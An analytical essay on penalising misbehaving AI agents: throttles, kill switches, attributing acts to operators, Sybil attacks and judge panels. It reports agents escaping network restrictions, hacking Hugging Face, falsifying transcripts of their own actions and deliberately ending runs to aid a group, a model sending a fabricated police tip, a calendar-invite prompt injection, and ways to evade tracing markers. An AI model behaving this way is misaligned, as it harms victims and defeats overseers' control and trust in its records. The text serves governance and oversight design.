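Network access is easy to cut off but hard to throttle. Most of what an agent sends is text. If a command takes about one kilobyte, a line running at 56 kilobits a second, the speed of a 1990s dial-up modem, can carry seven commands every second. Reducing bandwidth would hamper an agent that handles video but would hardly slow one that sends orders or fraudulent messages. A useful network throttle has to limit the number of requests, as httpi proposes.

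An agent in the cloud can evade a complete block, because internet providers generally block addresses and the agent can obtain a new one or send its traffic through another machine. The block may also affect other customers who share the old address. A company that owns the network can instead force all traffic through one gateway that permits only approved destinations, but the gateway must have no gaps. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the internet restrictions on its training environment, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

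Withdrawing credentials is better suited to misconduct that needs little computing. To defraud a shop of $3,000, the hypothetical agent needs an account there and some way to receive the money. Cancelling its payment rights would block that route even if all its chips kept running, and the agent could still do other work. The service could also lower a spending limit or remove a single permission, so the penalty could be gradual.

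Agents often borrow a person's credentials, which makes their access difficult to withdraw in practice. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that pays a supplier twice using a real employee's login, so that security software records an authorised user doing an authorised task. Cancelling the login would also lock out the employee. Several of the specialists IT Brew interviewed recommend giving each agent its own identity, and one, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular, wants each agent's permissions to cover only specific tasks.

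Old credentials also tend to keep working. *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security company GitGuardian found that 64 per cent of the valid secrets (passwords, keys and similar credentials) discovered in 2022 still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian is a vendor with an interest in the problem, and the figure isn't specific to agents. But the article's title suggests a plausible explanation, which is that owners leave a key working because they don't know which other programs rely on it. Sherlock suggests credentials that expire by themselves. A service can then impose the penalty by not renewing them, much as with a compute licence.

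### The stop controls of 2026

Companies began using several fast switches in 2026, after agents caused damage outside their developers' test systems. In July, agents in one of OpenAI's internal security evaluations got past their internet restrictions and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then imposed a large withdrawal of compute on itself by pausing the use of its frontier models in research clusters for runs that could, among other things, execute code.

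In the September incident, OpenAI's monitoring system detected that the model had reached the chatbot, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, NDTV reports.

In November, OpenAI announced a central service called Control Room to close that gap. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each research job receives an identification number, which it includes whenever it requests output from a model. The software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. To stop a job, a monitoring system sends the job's number to Control Room, which then refuses the job's later requests. The check happens where the model produces output because researchers change their own code too often for OpenAI to rely on that code for safety.

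Output can continue for up to 35 seconds after the instruction to stop, because the system temporarily stores permissions to cope with the volume of requests. If Control Room fails, it denies every request, so an outage would also stop jobs that nobody meant to stop. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that a stopped job's other programs may keep running without the model, and that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no count of false alarms.

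The 35 seconds start only after the decision to stop the job. Axios reports that OpenAI's revised procedure requires staff who receive an alert to pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Pausing by default suits an emergency stop but not a lasting penalty.

Control Room covers OpenAI's research, while other companies sell switches to businesses that use agents. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, introduced its AI Kill Switch early in November as a quick control over access to models. An authorised administrator can stop an agent, prevent it from restarting on chosen machines and remove its access to the company's network. CrowdStrike advertises this as terminating the agent where it runs, but according to the same announcement, the switch works first at a gateway and will reach the user's machine "soon". EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch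 as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that controls for user devices, cloud systems and identities are still in development.

One competing product, from Trust3 AI, comes a little closer to a sanction. It can act automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set level, according to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*. A business could use this to reduce an agent's rights in response to its record, but only on the business's own system.

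Government guidance also concentrates on the organisation running the agent. On 16 October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, intelligence agency NSA and cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. An executive order now requires federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

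The guide from NIST, NSA and CISA recommends ten voluntary practices, including giving agents only the access they need, routing network traffic through a monitored gateway and building ways to block agents or shut them down quickly. Organisations should also preserve the models and computing environments needed for an investigation, and test their controls before restarting an agent, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The need to preserve those models and environments is a good reason to block an agent's model access before considering its power supply.

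In their guide, NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as a significant action that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. This definition excludes fraud that an operator orders its agent to commit, where a threatened penalty is most likely to work. The guide is mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them.

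Congress has considered making some of this compulsory. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep a working means of halting them. A Senate bill announced in September also proposes an emergency button. Both were still proposals when IT Brew described them that autumn. They would ensure that a developer could stop its own system, but they would not require cloud companies, utilities or other model companies to refuse service to the same agent.

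None of these controls is a collective sanction, because one party operates each existing switch and the bills are aimed at individual developers. The existing switches do show that a company can quickly stop an agent within its own systems once it decides to, but few companies seem ready to automate that decision. In a January survey of 418 information technology and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, only 11 per cent said they automatically blocked an agent that acted outside its job, PYMNTS reports. Another 38 per cent waited for a person to approve the action, and 24 per cent only logged it.

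Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, argues in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that stopping an agent is easier than knowing which one to stop in time. His company has a commercial interest in detection, but the incidents of 2026 support him. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July and that nobody detected it for 72 days.

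## Tying an act to someone who can be sanctioned

Identifying which agent to stop is hard because the evidence is usually split between the victim and the agent's providers. In the invented case, the shop that lost $3,000 has an order, a customer account, a payment and some network addresses, but these don't identify the agent or its operator. The providers know their customer and how much computing it used, but they can't tell that one job among thousands defrauded a shop. Somebody has to connect the two sets of records, and there are several links between the act and a person who could be penalized for it.

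| Link | Who holds the evidence | What helps | How it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act to account | Victim and provider, half each | Matching messages and times against logs | Deleted logs, stolen logins, privately run models |
| Account to agent instance | Operator, sometimes the provider | A separate identifier and login for each agent | Many agents on one login |
| Instance to model | Provider or chip | Attestation | Altered or renamed models |
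| Account to operator | Provider | Customer identity checks | Borrowed names, shell companies |
| Model to developer | Developer | Attestation, published records | Models that others have retrained or merged |

### From the act to an account

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem agent attribution. Investigators can already solve it for a single incident using platform records, payments and court orders. But each incident needs its own investigation across several organisations, and Chocron and colleagues expect agents to cause incidents faster than people can investigate them.

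Their shortcut is a distinctive marker, which they call a canary. An authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts the marker into material the agent is about to read and notes the time. It then asks the companies that host models to search for the marker in their logs from a short period around that time. A company that finds it knows which session and account received it, and can warn, throttle or suspend the customer without showing the authority anyone else's conversations.

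The marker can be as simple as an invented reference code in a message from customer support. This works when the operator isn't hiding, but an operator who expects a marker can have a program reword every message before the model sees it. Chocron and colleagues therefore use features that survive rewording, such as the topic and tone of a phone call. Any one feature is common, so the authority secretly picks a combination. In the tests on conversations, it chose from a list of 30. Suppose it plants five and counts any three of them as a match. The operator has to suppress at least three of the five without knowing which they are, and can be certain of escaping only by removing 28 of the 30. Since the agent needs much of that information to reply sensibly, removing it would also spoil the fraud.

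Chocron and colleagues report that they detected exact codes almost perfectly when operators did not try to evade detection, and that the subtler markers withstood deliberate rewriting. They ran the tests on synthetic conversations, archived web pages and their own hacking agent, so it is less clear how many false matches would turn up in a busy company's live logs.

A planted marker also requires an agent that is still active, and the hypothetical agent might defraud the shop once and move on. The shop could instead submit any sufficiently long and unusual passage that the agent read at the time, such as the order confirmation, provided the model company still had the logs. The false police tip went unnoticed for 72 days, so a company that deleted its logs after 30 days could not have traced it.

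Chocron and colleagues exclude operators that run their own copy of a model. The hypothetical operator rents its chips from ten cloud companies, and if it runs an openly published model on them, no model company has a record of the conversation with the shop. The shop would have to start tracing the operator from the payment or a network address instead.

### From the account to a person

Banks must verify their customers' identities so that investigators can connect a payment to a person. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) compares identifying the people behind agents to these rules. A cloud company that checked its customers this way could identify who held an account. It still could not tell which of a customer's agents had committed a fraud, and an operator could avoid the check by renting from a company that did not verify its customers.

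An identifier for each agent would narrow the search. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes partial identifiers, which several agents may share, from cryptographic ones, which are unique even without a central issuer. The name of the underlying model, for example, is a partial identifier that may apply to thousands of agents. Even unique identifiers don't prove that two agents have different operators, since one operator can generate as many identifiers as it likes.

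A sanction needs an identifier that leads back to a person. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a national identity layer in China that does this. A person proves their identity once, then links each agent by registering its public key and accepting a signed credential. Smaller agents that share the parent agent's connection to its tools inherit the link, so an operator can't shed responsibility by handing them a task. The paper also defends keeping legal names from the platforms and trading partners an agent deals with, because individuals and small businesses have good reason not to reveal themselves to all of them. A collective sanction is compatible with this kind of privacy if someone can identify the person behind an agent after a proven breach, but whoever can do so holds a good deal of power.

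Attestation could settle disputes about whether the operator's agent or an impostor committed the act. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) presents a prototype that checks the operator's biometrics, keeps identities on a blockchain and proves cryptographically which program ran. The prototype treats the program's code as its identity, so nobody can secretly substitute another program. But a routine update also changes the code, so the scheme would need a rule for carrying a bad record over to the new version. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes identity schemes for agents as early-stage work whose effectiveness at scale cannot yet be judged.

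### Which copies are the same agent

Arbel and colleagues begin with a story set in 2030, in which a user lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The small models that tested the connections no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the routing. They ask how many AI actors there were. The answer could be one, 18 or dozens, depending on whether an actor is a running copy, a model or a group with a shared goal.

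Providers need to decide exactly what a throttle applies to. Suppose they limit one running copy of the invented agent to a tenth of its normal speed. The operator can start nine more copies under the same limit and recover the original speed across all ten combined. If providers cut the copy off instead, the operator can restart it from a saved file with its memory intact. The limit therefore has to apply to something that isn't duplicated when the software is copied.

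Shutting down an instance harms almost nobody else and is a good way to stop harm in progress, but it is nearly worthless as a penalty. A sanction on the model reaches every hosted copy. This may be the right measure if training gave the model a tendency to cheat, and it gives the developer a strong reason to correct the fault. But it punishes customers who use the model honestly, and it misses private copies.

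The operator is usually the better target for deterrence because it keeps the profit, chooses the agent's instructions and permissions, and remains the same party however many copies of the agent it runs. But sanctioning the operator requires finding it. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a law article that treats agents with no identifiable developer or operator as a separate category. Providers can only block instances and accounts of those agents as they find them.

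An operator may also be a company with no assets, which its owner can abandon after a sanction. Passing the penalty on to the owner, as *httpi* does, prevents this, but works better for a single owner than for thousands of shareholders.

Arbel and colleagues doubt that sanctions on people will be enough. The person responsible may be abroad, bankrupt or dead, and even a careful person can't foresee or supervise everything an agent decides. They compare relying on human liability alone to a legal system that could punish Wal-Mart for an employee's murderous rampage but couldn't punish the employee. They distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an AI's act to a person, from "thick" identity, which sorts AIs into lasting agents with coherent goals that a penalty could influence.

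To achieve both, they propose the "A-corp", a registered company that humans own and AIs run. It would hold its own money and compute, and an AI acting for it would have to present a digital certificate. The AIs in charge would need this money and compute for their goals, so they would have reason to share control only with AIs that shared those goals. Companies that managed this badly would tend to run out of money, and Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents that respond to penalties.

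A throttle suits this design because it takes away something the AIs in charge need, whether or not they care about the law. But the argument depends on how such companies would evolve, and there is little experience to test it against. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) reports that Argentina's government sent Congress a bill on 29 May to create companies run entirely by AI agents. An agent committing fraud also has no reason to present its certificate, so shops and providers would have to refuse agents without one. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough and look to legal mandates, including controls on access to compute.

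### The price of a new name

Even a well-chosen sanction fails if the operator can easily return under another name or use many names at once. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) introduced the term "Sybil attack" for forging multiple identities and showed how hard such attacks are to prevent without a trusted authority.

Two strangers on a network can prove that they are separate parties only by doing something a single party could not, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. This test is weak because some parties have much more computing power than others. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest member the network accepts can pass as ρ members, rounded down. A company with 500 accelerators could appear as 500 members in a network that requires each to have one. The tests must also be simultaneous, or the attacker can reuse the same machines to pass them one after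 another and create as many identities as it wants.

Letting existing members vouch for new ones does not stop an attacker from obtaining many identities. Once an attacker controls enough identities to supply the required vouchers, it can admit any number of others. If honest members don't coordinate when they run their tests, even an attacker with minimal resources can obtain |C|/q identities (rounded down), where |C| is the number of honest members and q is the number of vouchers each newcomer needs. With 1,000 honest members and ten vouchers per newcomer, the attacker can obtain 100 identities.

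Douceur concludes that a large network can't realistically meet the conditions for doing without an identity authority. Schemes that aim to govern agents without a central authority would therefore still need one to establish who is who. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* adds that certification usually requires a manual or in-person check, which can be slow and expensive, and that the authority must find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

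Whitewashing means using new identities one after another to escape a bad record. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*, found that a large degree of cooperation can survive even when people can easily change their names, if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from members with good reputations. Without that poor treatment, a cheat would lose nothing by returning under a new name. The drawback is that honest newcomers are treated poorly too. *Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of seminar slides, calls distrusting newcomers inefficient and also considers charging for identifiers.

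The cost of a new identity therefore limits the size of any sanction. Let F be what it would cost the operator to serve out a throttle, and R the full cost of starting again under a new name, including any lost business. The operator will choose whichever is cheaper, so the most the sanction can cost is min(F, R). If R is $2,000 in the invented case, with a 0.3 probability of being caught, the expected penalty is at most

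0.3 × $2,000 = $600

against a gain of $3,000. A permanent cut-off would be no more frightening than a short one. At a profit of $500 a day, the operator would rather buy a new identity than sit out any cut-off longer than four days.

The threat balances the gain only if 0.3 × R is at least $3,000, so a new identity must cost at least $10,000, or 20 days' profit for the hypothetical operator. The scheme could charge this as an entry fee, which would keep out small operators, or collect it as dues by limiting what newcomers earn during a probation period. A newcomer limited to half the normal profit would give up $250 a day, so its probation would have to last 40 days.

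A refundable deposit of $10,000, which the operator loses if somebody proves a breach, is easier on honest newcomers. It costs them only the return they could have earned on the money, which is $500 a year at 5 per cent. But the deposit must stay locked long enough for a breach to be discovered, which can take months.

A waiting period alone would be a poor form of probation, because an operator could register ten names on the same day, use one and keep the other nine in reserve until they counted as established. The operator has to tie up separate money or work for each identity at the same time, as with Douceur's puzzles. Checking that each name belongs to a real person makes new names harder still to get, but no harder than buying or stealing somebody else's.

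### The Hugging Face incident

These difficulties arose together in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. It didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible.

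An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. When it contacted Hugging Face, the two companies discovered that they had been tracking the same credentials. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that the agents had used. It took nine days from the start of the intrusion to link the attack to OpenAI, even though both companies had extensive records and were willing to compare them. Chocron and colleagues point out that the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene.

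Acting faster could have punished the wrong people. The agents used Hugging Face users' login details, which were already exposed on the internet. An automatic court that sanctioned the owners of those logins would have throttled people whose only fault was failing to protect a password or key.

The public didn't learn how many agents were involved until late August. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts the figure of 700 with the one or two agents people had previously assumed. In all, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. The investigators in Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) worked from about 1,300 transcripts supplied by OpenAI. In more than 7 per cent of them, agents had falsified what the record showed of their actions.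 The falsifications the investigators saw were obvious tests, and they found no successful change to the underlying source of the transcripts, but logs are still safe evidence only if the agent can't write to them.

The investigation also shows why instances are poor targets. One agent handed its work to another that had the same task and a larger budget. Others deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the group, so the threat of a shutdown would presumably have done little to deter them. Separating the 700 attackers from the other 500 or so would have taken a lot of work, and the model that drove most of the activity could still have run again.

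OpenAI shut down the whole family of models instead. By 23 July it believed it had stopped all work involving them, but on 29 July it found and stopped another version still in light use. Even a company that controls every copy of a model may need several days to find them all.

Once OpenAI had established the source of the attack, it was clear who was responsible. Pearson notes in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* that the case was unusual because OpenAI was both the model's creator and its user. She contrasts it with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that anyone can run on their own machine with any model, possibly one that several people have modified in turn. If an anonymous operator had launched the attack from such machines, Hugging Face would have had no second company to compare records with.

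## Deciding together that a sanction is due

After investigators trace a harmful act to an operator, someone must decide whether the act broke a rule and deserves a penalty. In the invented case, the shop's owner claims the agent took $3,000 by fraud, and the operator may answer that the owner misread the terms of the sale. Designers of decentralised schemes would give this decision to a group, because a group is harder to bribe than one judge and can be more accurate. Both advantages depend on the members judging independently.

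### What nine judges can get right

Suppose nine judges hear the case and each is right 80 per cent of the time, whether the operator is guilty or innocent. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that at least k of them vote to convict a guilty operator is

P(k) = Σ C(9, j) × 0.8^j × 0.2^(9 − j), summed from j = k to j = 9

where C(9, j) is the number of ways of choosing j judges from nine. Swapping 0.8 and 0.2 gives the probability of convicting an innocent operator. With a simple majority of five votes, the panel convicts 98 per cent of the guilty and 2 per cent of the innocent, which is far better than any one of its members could do. A six-vote rule lowers these figures to 91 per cent and 0.3 per cent. Unanimity protects the innocent almost completely but convicts only 13 per cent of the guilty, because one mistaken or bribed judge is enough to prevent a conviction.

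Small error rates matter more when most accusations are false. If 100 of 1,000 accused operators are guilty, a majority vote convicts 98 of them and about 18 of the 900 innocent ones. Under the six-vote rule, the panel convicts 91 guilty operators and about three innocent ones. Losing seven correct convictions to spare 15 innocent operators seems worthwhile for a long throttle, though perhaps not for a brief one.

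All of this fails if the judges make the same mistakes, as AI judges built on the same model probably would. Nine identical copies, given the same evidence and instructions, would tend to reach the same verdict. If they always did, the panel would convict 80 per cent of the guilty and 20 per cent of the innocent, no matter how many votes the rule required.

A milder, more realistic assumption is that something in the evidence misleads every copy in 10 per cent of cases. In the other 90 per cent, the copies err independently, at a rate that keeps each copy's overall accuracy at 80 per cent.

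| Votes needed | Guilty convicted, independent judges | Innocent convicted, independent judges | Guilty convicted, shared mistakes | Innocent convicted, shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 9 | 99.7% | 8.6% | 90.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 of 9 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 89.9% | 10.1% |
| 6 of 9 | 91.4% | 0.3% | 88.9% | 10.0% |
| 7 of 9 | 73.8% | 0.03% | 83.8% | 10.0% |
| 9 of 9 | 13.4% | under 0.001% | 31.2% | 10.0% |

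Among the same 1,000 operators, a majority vote of these judges would convict 90 guilty and 91 innocent ones, so about half of those punished would have done nothing wrong. Requiring more votes would barely reduce wrongful convictions, because the copies vote unanimously when something misleads them all. Adding more copies would not help either.

An operator could also cause the shared mistake deliberately. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls ‘AI governance’ a “bad idea”* describes an attack in which somebody sends the victim a calendar invitation containing hidden instructions. When ChatGPT reads the calendar, the instructions make it search the victim's private emails and forward the data to the attacker. An operator that submits its own logs as evidence could plant similar instructions in them. Text that fools one copy of a model will probably fool the other eight.

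Using models from several companies should reduce the overlap, but the models may have been trained on much of the same material. Before trusting a panel, its operator could test it on old cases with known answers and count how often the judges are wrong together. Testing each judge separately would miss the problem, since every judge in the example is right 80 per cent of the time in both halves of the table.

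### Voting on whether an agent may run

In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra and colleagues propose that the people an agent affects decide, at the end of each period, whether it may run for another. The decision does not require a finding of guilt. Supporters pay to keep the agent running and objectors pay to stop it, using a currency separate from computing power. The agent has none of this currency, so it cannot vote for itself.

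Each side's score is

S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where c₁ to cₙ are the payments on that side. The rule comes from quadratic funding, a way of dividing grants that favours projects with many separate contributors. In the worked example from Chandra and colleagues, five supporters pay 4 each. The square root of 4 is 2, so the roots add up to 10 and the score is 100. A single objector pays 36, which has a root of 6 and therefore a score of 36. The objector has paid more than all the supporters combined, 36 against 20, but the supporters have the higher score.

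The agent can run only if outside evaluators have certified that it is within safe limits, the supporters' score reaches a minimum, and their lead over the objectors is large enough. The lead must be larger for the agent to start than to continue. Suppose the thresholds are 50 to start and 20 to continue. In the example, the supporters lead by 64, so the agent starts. If a second objector then pays 4, the objectors' score rises from 36 to 64 and the lead falls to 36, which is enough for the agent to continue but not to start. If a third objector pays 4, both sides have 100 and the agent stops. The gap between the thresholds keeps small changes in opinion from repeatedly switching the agent on and off. A larger lead also gives the agent more computing power, but only up to the certified safety ceiling.

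Chandra and colleagues prove that people who object to running an agent have no reason to pay in support of it. For supporters, the proof needs an extra condition. If the agent does not run, contributors get their money back plus a bonus for paying early, so a supporter who would gain more from the bonus than from the agent would want the vote to fail. To rule this out, a supporter's payment plus the bonus must not exceed what the agent is worth to them. The main theorem, that breadth of support decides the result, also assumes that participants know one another's preferences.

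Under the square-root rule, dividing a payment equally among m names multiplies its score by m, so a participant can gain a lot by using false identities. If the objector in the example divided the 36 equally among nine names, the score would rise from 36 to 324, and with 36 names it would be 1,296. Chandra and colleagues assume that some other system has already verified that each participant is a separate human, and they acknowledge that the rule only partly corrects for wealth. Even with that verification, the objector could raise the score by sharing the money with eight willing friends.

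### Facts, harm and popularity

The vote decides only whether an agent may run. After that, according to Chandra and colleagues, attestation can establish facts such as whether the agent stayed inside its sandbox and used only permitted tools, but establishing that anyone suffered harm takes an audit or something like a court. A finding of harm is therefore provisional at first. Anyone who disputes it can challenge it within a limited period, and an appeal goes to a slower process that people trust more. If the finding survives, the company that deployed the agent loses its deposit.

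In the invented case, attestation might prove that the operator's agent sent the order to the shop, but whether the order was fraudulent would remain a question of harm. Even if the shop's owner proved fraud, he might get nothing, because the compensation rule divides the deposit among harmed people who had already paid to object. A victim who has never heard of an agent has no reason to do that.

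Because the vote is separate from the finding, an agent can lose the vote without having broken any rule, or win it after a proven fraud if enough people still find it useful. A rival who loses business to the agent may object on the same terms as a victim, because the model counts how much each person gains or loses, whatever the reason. This is defensible for a decision about a shared resource, such as an agent that manages a city's electricity, but it is a poor way to punish misconduct because it treats unpopularity as guilt.

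Chandra and colleagues limit the model to agents with an identifiable community of affected people, a record that others can check, and effects that are serious but reversible. Their best candidates include agents that allocate a city's resources, manage a DAO's funds or run shared scientific computing. They exclude weapons and anything else irreversible, but concede that even a suitable agent may do something irreversible before a halt takes effect. The invented agent fits the model badly because its victims are strangers to one another and to it.

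They think the deepest problem is that an agent may influence the people who vote on it. It could persuade voters directly, fake popular support, or behave well while voters are watching. Past behaviour is one of the strongest reasons to trust an agent, so an agent that wanted votes would have a strong incentive to build a good reputation first. The square-root rule makes even small favours worth seeking. In the worked example, persuading ten people to pay 1 each would raise the supporters' score from 100 to 400, though the supporters would still have paid less in total than the lone objector.

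Chandra and colleagues define a vote as robust if its result stays the same whenever the agent's influence changes people's valuations by no more than a set amount, δ. They can't show that any mechanism they have meets this definition. As partial protections, they propose basing liability on verified outcomes instead of opinion, separating those who operate an agent from those who govern it, and halting the agent with a pause that can be reviewed. All three help less where harm is hard to verify, because people then have to rely more on how they feel about the agent.

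### Betting on what a human would decide

Judges might be harder to charm if they lost money for being wrong. Under *httpi*, AI judges bet on what a human judge would decide. The idea resembles one attributed to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, in which readers help moderate a website. Downvoting a post means betting $1 that the moderator, Scott, would ban it. Scott reviews a random sample of heavily downvoted posts, and his decisions settle the bets on them. If the predictions become accurate enough, the site can automatically ban any post with enough downvotes, so one person can moderate a site the size of Reddit.

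The method reduces the work of judging, but it is only as fair as the judge the bettors are predicting. If Scott tends to side with large companies, successful bettors will learn to do the same. The method works best when many people bet and the human reviews enough cases to make dishonest bets expensive.

Suppose a human reviews one case in 20 and the court cancels the bets on the rest. A rival who stands to gain $500 if the invented agent loses a day's business might bet on a false conviction. With a 5 per cent chance of review, the rival's expected loss exceeds that gain only if the bet is over $10,000. Honest bettors could take the other side, but few would study a $3,000 dispute for a bet that the court will probably cancel. Reviewing every case with unusually large bets or a severe penalty would partly solve this problem.

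Related proposals differ mainly in who makes the predictions. Wolters Kluwer's *The Predictive Path of Justice* suggests that practising lawyers, retired judges and industry experts could assess an arbitration case and buy shares in the outcome they think most likely. They would need to see evidence that normally only the parties, their lawyers and the tribunal see. In a case about an AI agent, this would expose the operator's trade secrets and its customers' messages to many more people.

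*Distilled human judgment reifying AI alignment*, by a member of the Ethereum Foundation's staff, compares its method to a teacher who can grade only 100 of 1,000 assignments and leaves the rest to AI systems. The foundation has run competitions on allocating money to software projects and on detecting wallets controlled by bots. These are useful tests of whether models can extend a small number of human judgments, but a wrong grant does less damage than throttling an innocent operator, and operators facing throttling have more reason to cheat than grant applicants do.

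Prediction markets, where users bet on events, already face the problem of captured judges. Somebody has to rule on what happened, and some markets leave this to holders of a token called UMA. The cryptocurrency investor a16z crypto objects that large holders rule on contracts they have bet on, which gives other users reason to doubt even fair rulings. The firm discusses replacing the token holders with a language model, with the exact model and instructions fixed on a blockchain in advance so that nobody could change the judge during a case. But a party with access to the same model could rehearse arguments until one worked, and using a single fixed model is the extreme case of using judges who share the same mistakes.

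Buterin opposes leaving governance to one AI system. According to CryptoSlate, he prefers an open market in which different developers contribute models and anyone can trigger a spot check by a human jury. For a sanction, the accused should be able to trigger that check, because random reviews keep bettors honest on average but can leave an individual operator's case unreviewed.

### Buying the vote

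Most DAOs give one vote per token, and people can buy tokens. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) collects evidence on how this works in practice. In an analysis of 342 DAOs, voters who each held more than 5 per cent of the votes on a proposal controlled 76.2 per cent of the voting power. Participation averaged about 6.3 per cent, compared with 70 to 80 per cent in traditional corporations. At that turnout, a group with just over 3.15 per cent of all votes can win even if every other participant opposes it. A separate study of 872 DAOs found that in 7.54 per cent of them, the project's own contributors had enough votes on average to decide the result alone.

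Voters may also profit from a bad decision. Balietti and colleagues describe how a trader could bet that a token's price will fall and then vote for something that makes it fall. In 2024, a large investor known as Humpy accumulated tokens in Compound, a lending service, and won a vote to move 30 per cent of the service's reserves to a vault controlled by Humpy's group. Many in the community considered this an attack.

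The best-known vote purchase took place in April 2022 at Beanstalk, another financial service run by a DAO. Balietti and colleagues put the theft at $182 million. Chigaros explains in a self-published popular book, *Governing the Ungoverned*, that the attacker used a flash loan, which is made without collateral and repaid within a single blockchain transaction. The attacker borrowed about $1 billion, gained 79 per cent of the votes and used them to approve a transfer of the DAO's funds. After repaying the loan, the attacker kept about $76 million.

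If a DAO decided sanctions in this way, somebody could borrow enough votes to secure a conviction. The Beanstalk attacker used a borrowed majority to take money from the treasury, but the same majority could have revoked a competitor's certificate. Counting only the tokens that people held before the accusation would defeat a flash loan, which lasts for only one transaction, but it would not have stopped Humpy, who built up a holding beforehand.

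Drawing judges by lot offers more protection, as long as an attacker cannot fill the pool with false identities. An attacker who needs five of the nine seats has about a 2 per cent chance of getting them with 20 per cent of the pool, and about a 27 per cent chance with 40 per cent. Weighting the lottery by tokens would bring back the original problem, because the attacker could buy better odds. Judges also need to disclose any business ties to the accused or its rivals, which is hard to enforce when they are anonymous. Balietti and colleagues note that anonymity makes both conflicts of interest and secret coalitions harder to detect.

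### Stopping an agent before the verdict

Chigaros estimates that a major DAO usually needs ten days to two weeks to debate a proposal, vote on it and carry it out, while trading bots make two to five decisions a second. An agent that repeated a $3,000 fraud once a day could take at least $30,000 before such a procedure ended.

In *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) agree that agents act faster than people can oversee them, and call for continuous supervision. But they warn that adding ever more layers of automatic controllers would leave humans with less to decide. They want humans to lead audits and record the goals they give agents, so that others can trace responsibility.

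One way to reconcile speed with a fair hearing is to throttle the agent briefly on weak evidence and require much stronger evidence for anything longer. Chandra and colleagues support a pause followed by review, but don't specify the length of the pause or the procedure. A scheme might require votes from four of the nine independent judges for a two-day pause and from six for a lasting sanction. The four-vote threshold would pause 99.7 per cent of guilty operators and 8.6 per cent of innocent ones.

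This error rate is high, but each mistake costs relatively little. If a complete cut-off costs the hypothetical operator its $500 daily profit, a two-day pause costs $1,000. If 900 of 1,000 accused operators are innocent, the judges would wrongly pause about 77 of them and owe $77,000 in total compensation. A $77 fee on each accusation would cover it. The estimate leaves out customers who don't return after the pause and assumes that the operator can stop paying for idle machines.

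A provisional throttle should also be narrow. If an agent is accused of making fraudulent payments, for example, the throttle could suspend only its payment rights. The operator must keep access to its records, because a cloud company that locks the whole account could prevent an innocent operator from retrieving the messages that would clear it.

The pause should end automatically unless the reviewers extend it. Otherwise a slow review becomes a punishment, and a group that lacks the votes for a lasting sanction can get one by doing nothing. The accuser should not be able to get another pause with the same evidence. This default is too lenient when the suspected harm is irreversible. Those cases should go to an emergency procedure that can keep the agent stopped until somebody establishes that it is safe.

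### Appeals, reinstatement and rivals

The two-stage procedure still allows some wrongful sanctions. These harm the operator and also weaken deterrence, because an operator gains less from making its agent behave if it may be throttled anyway.

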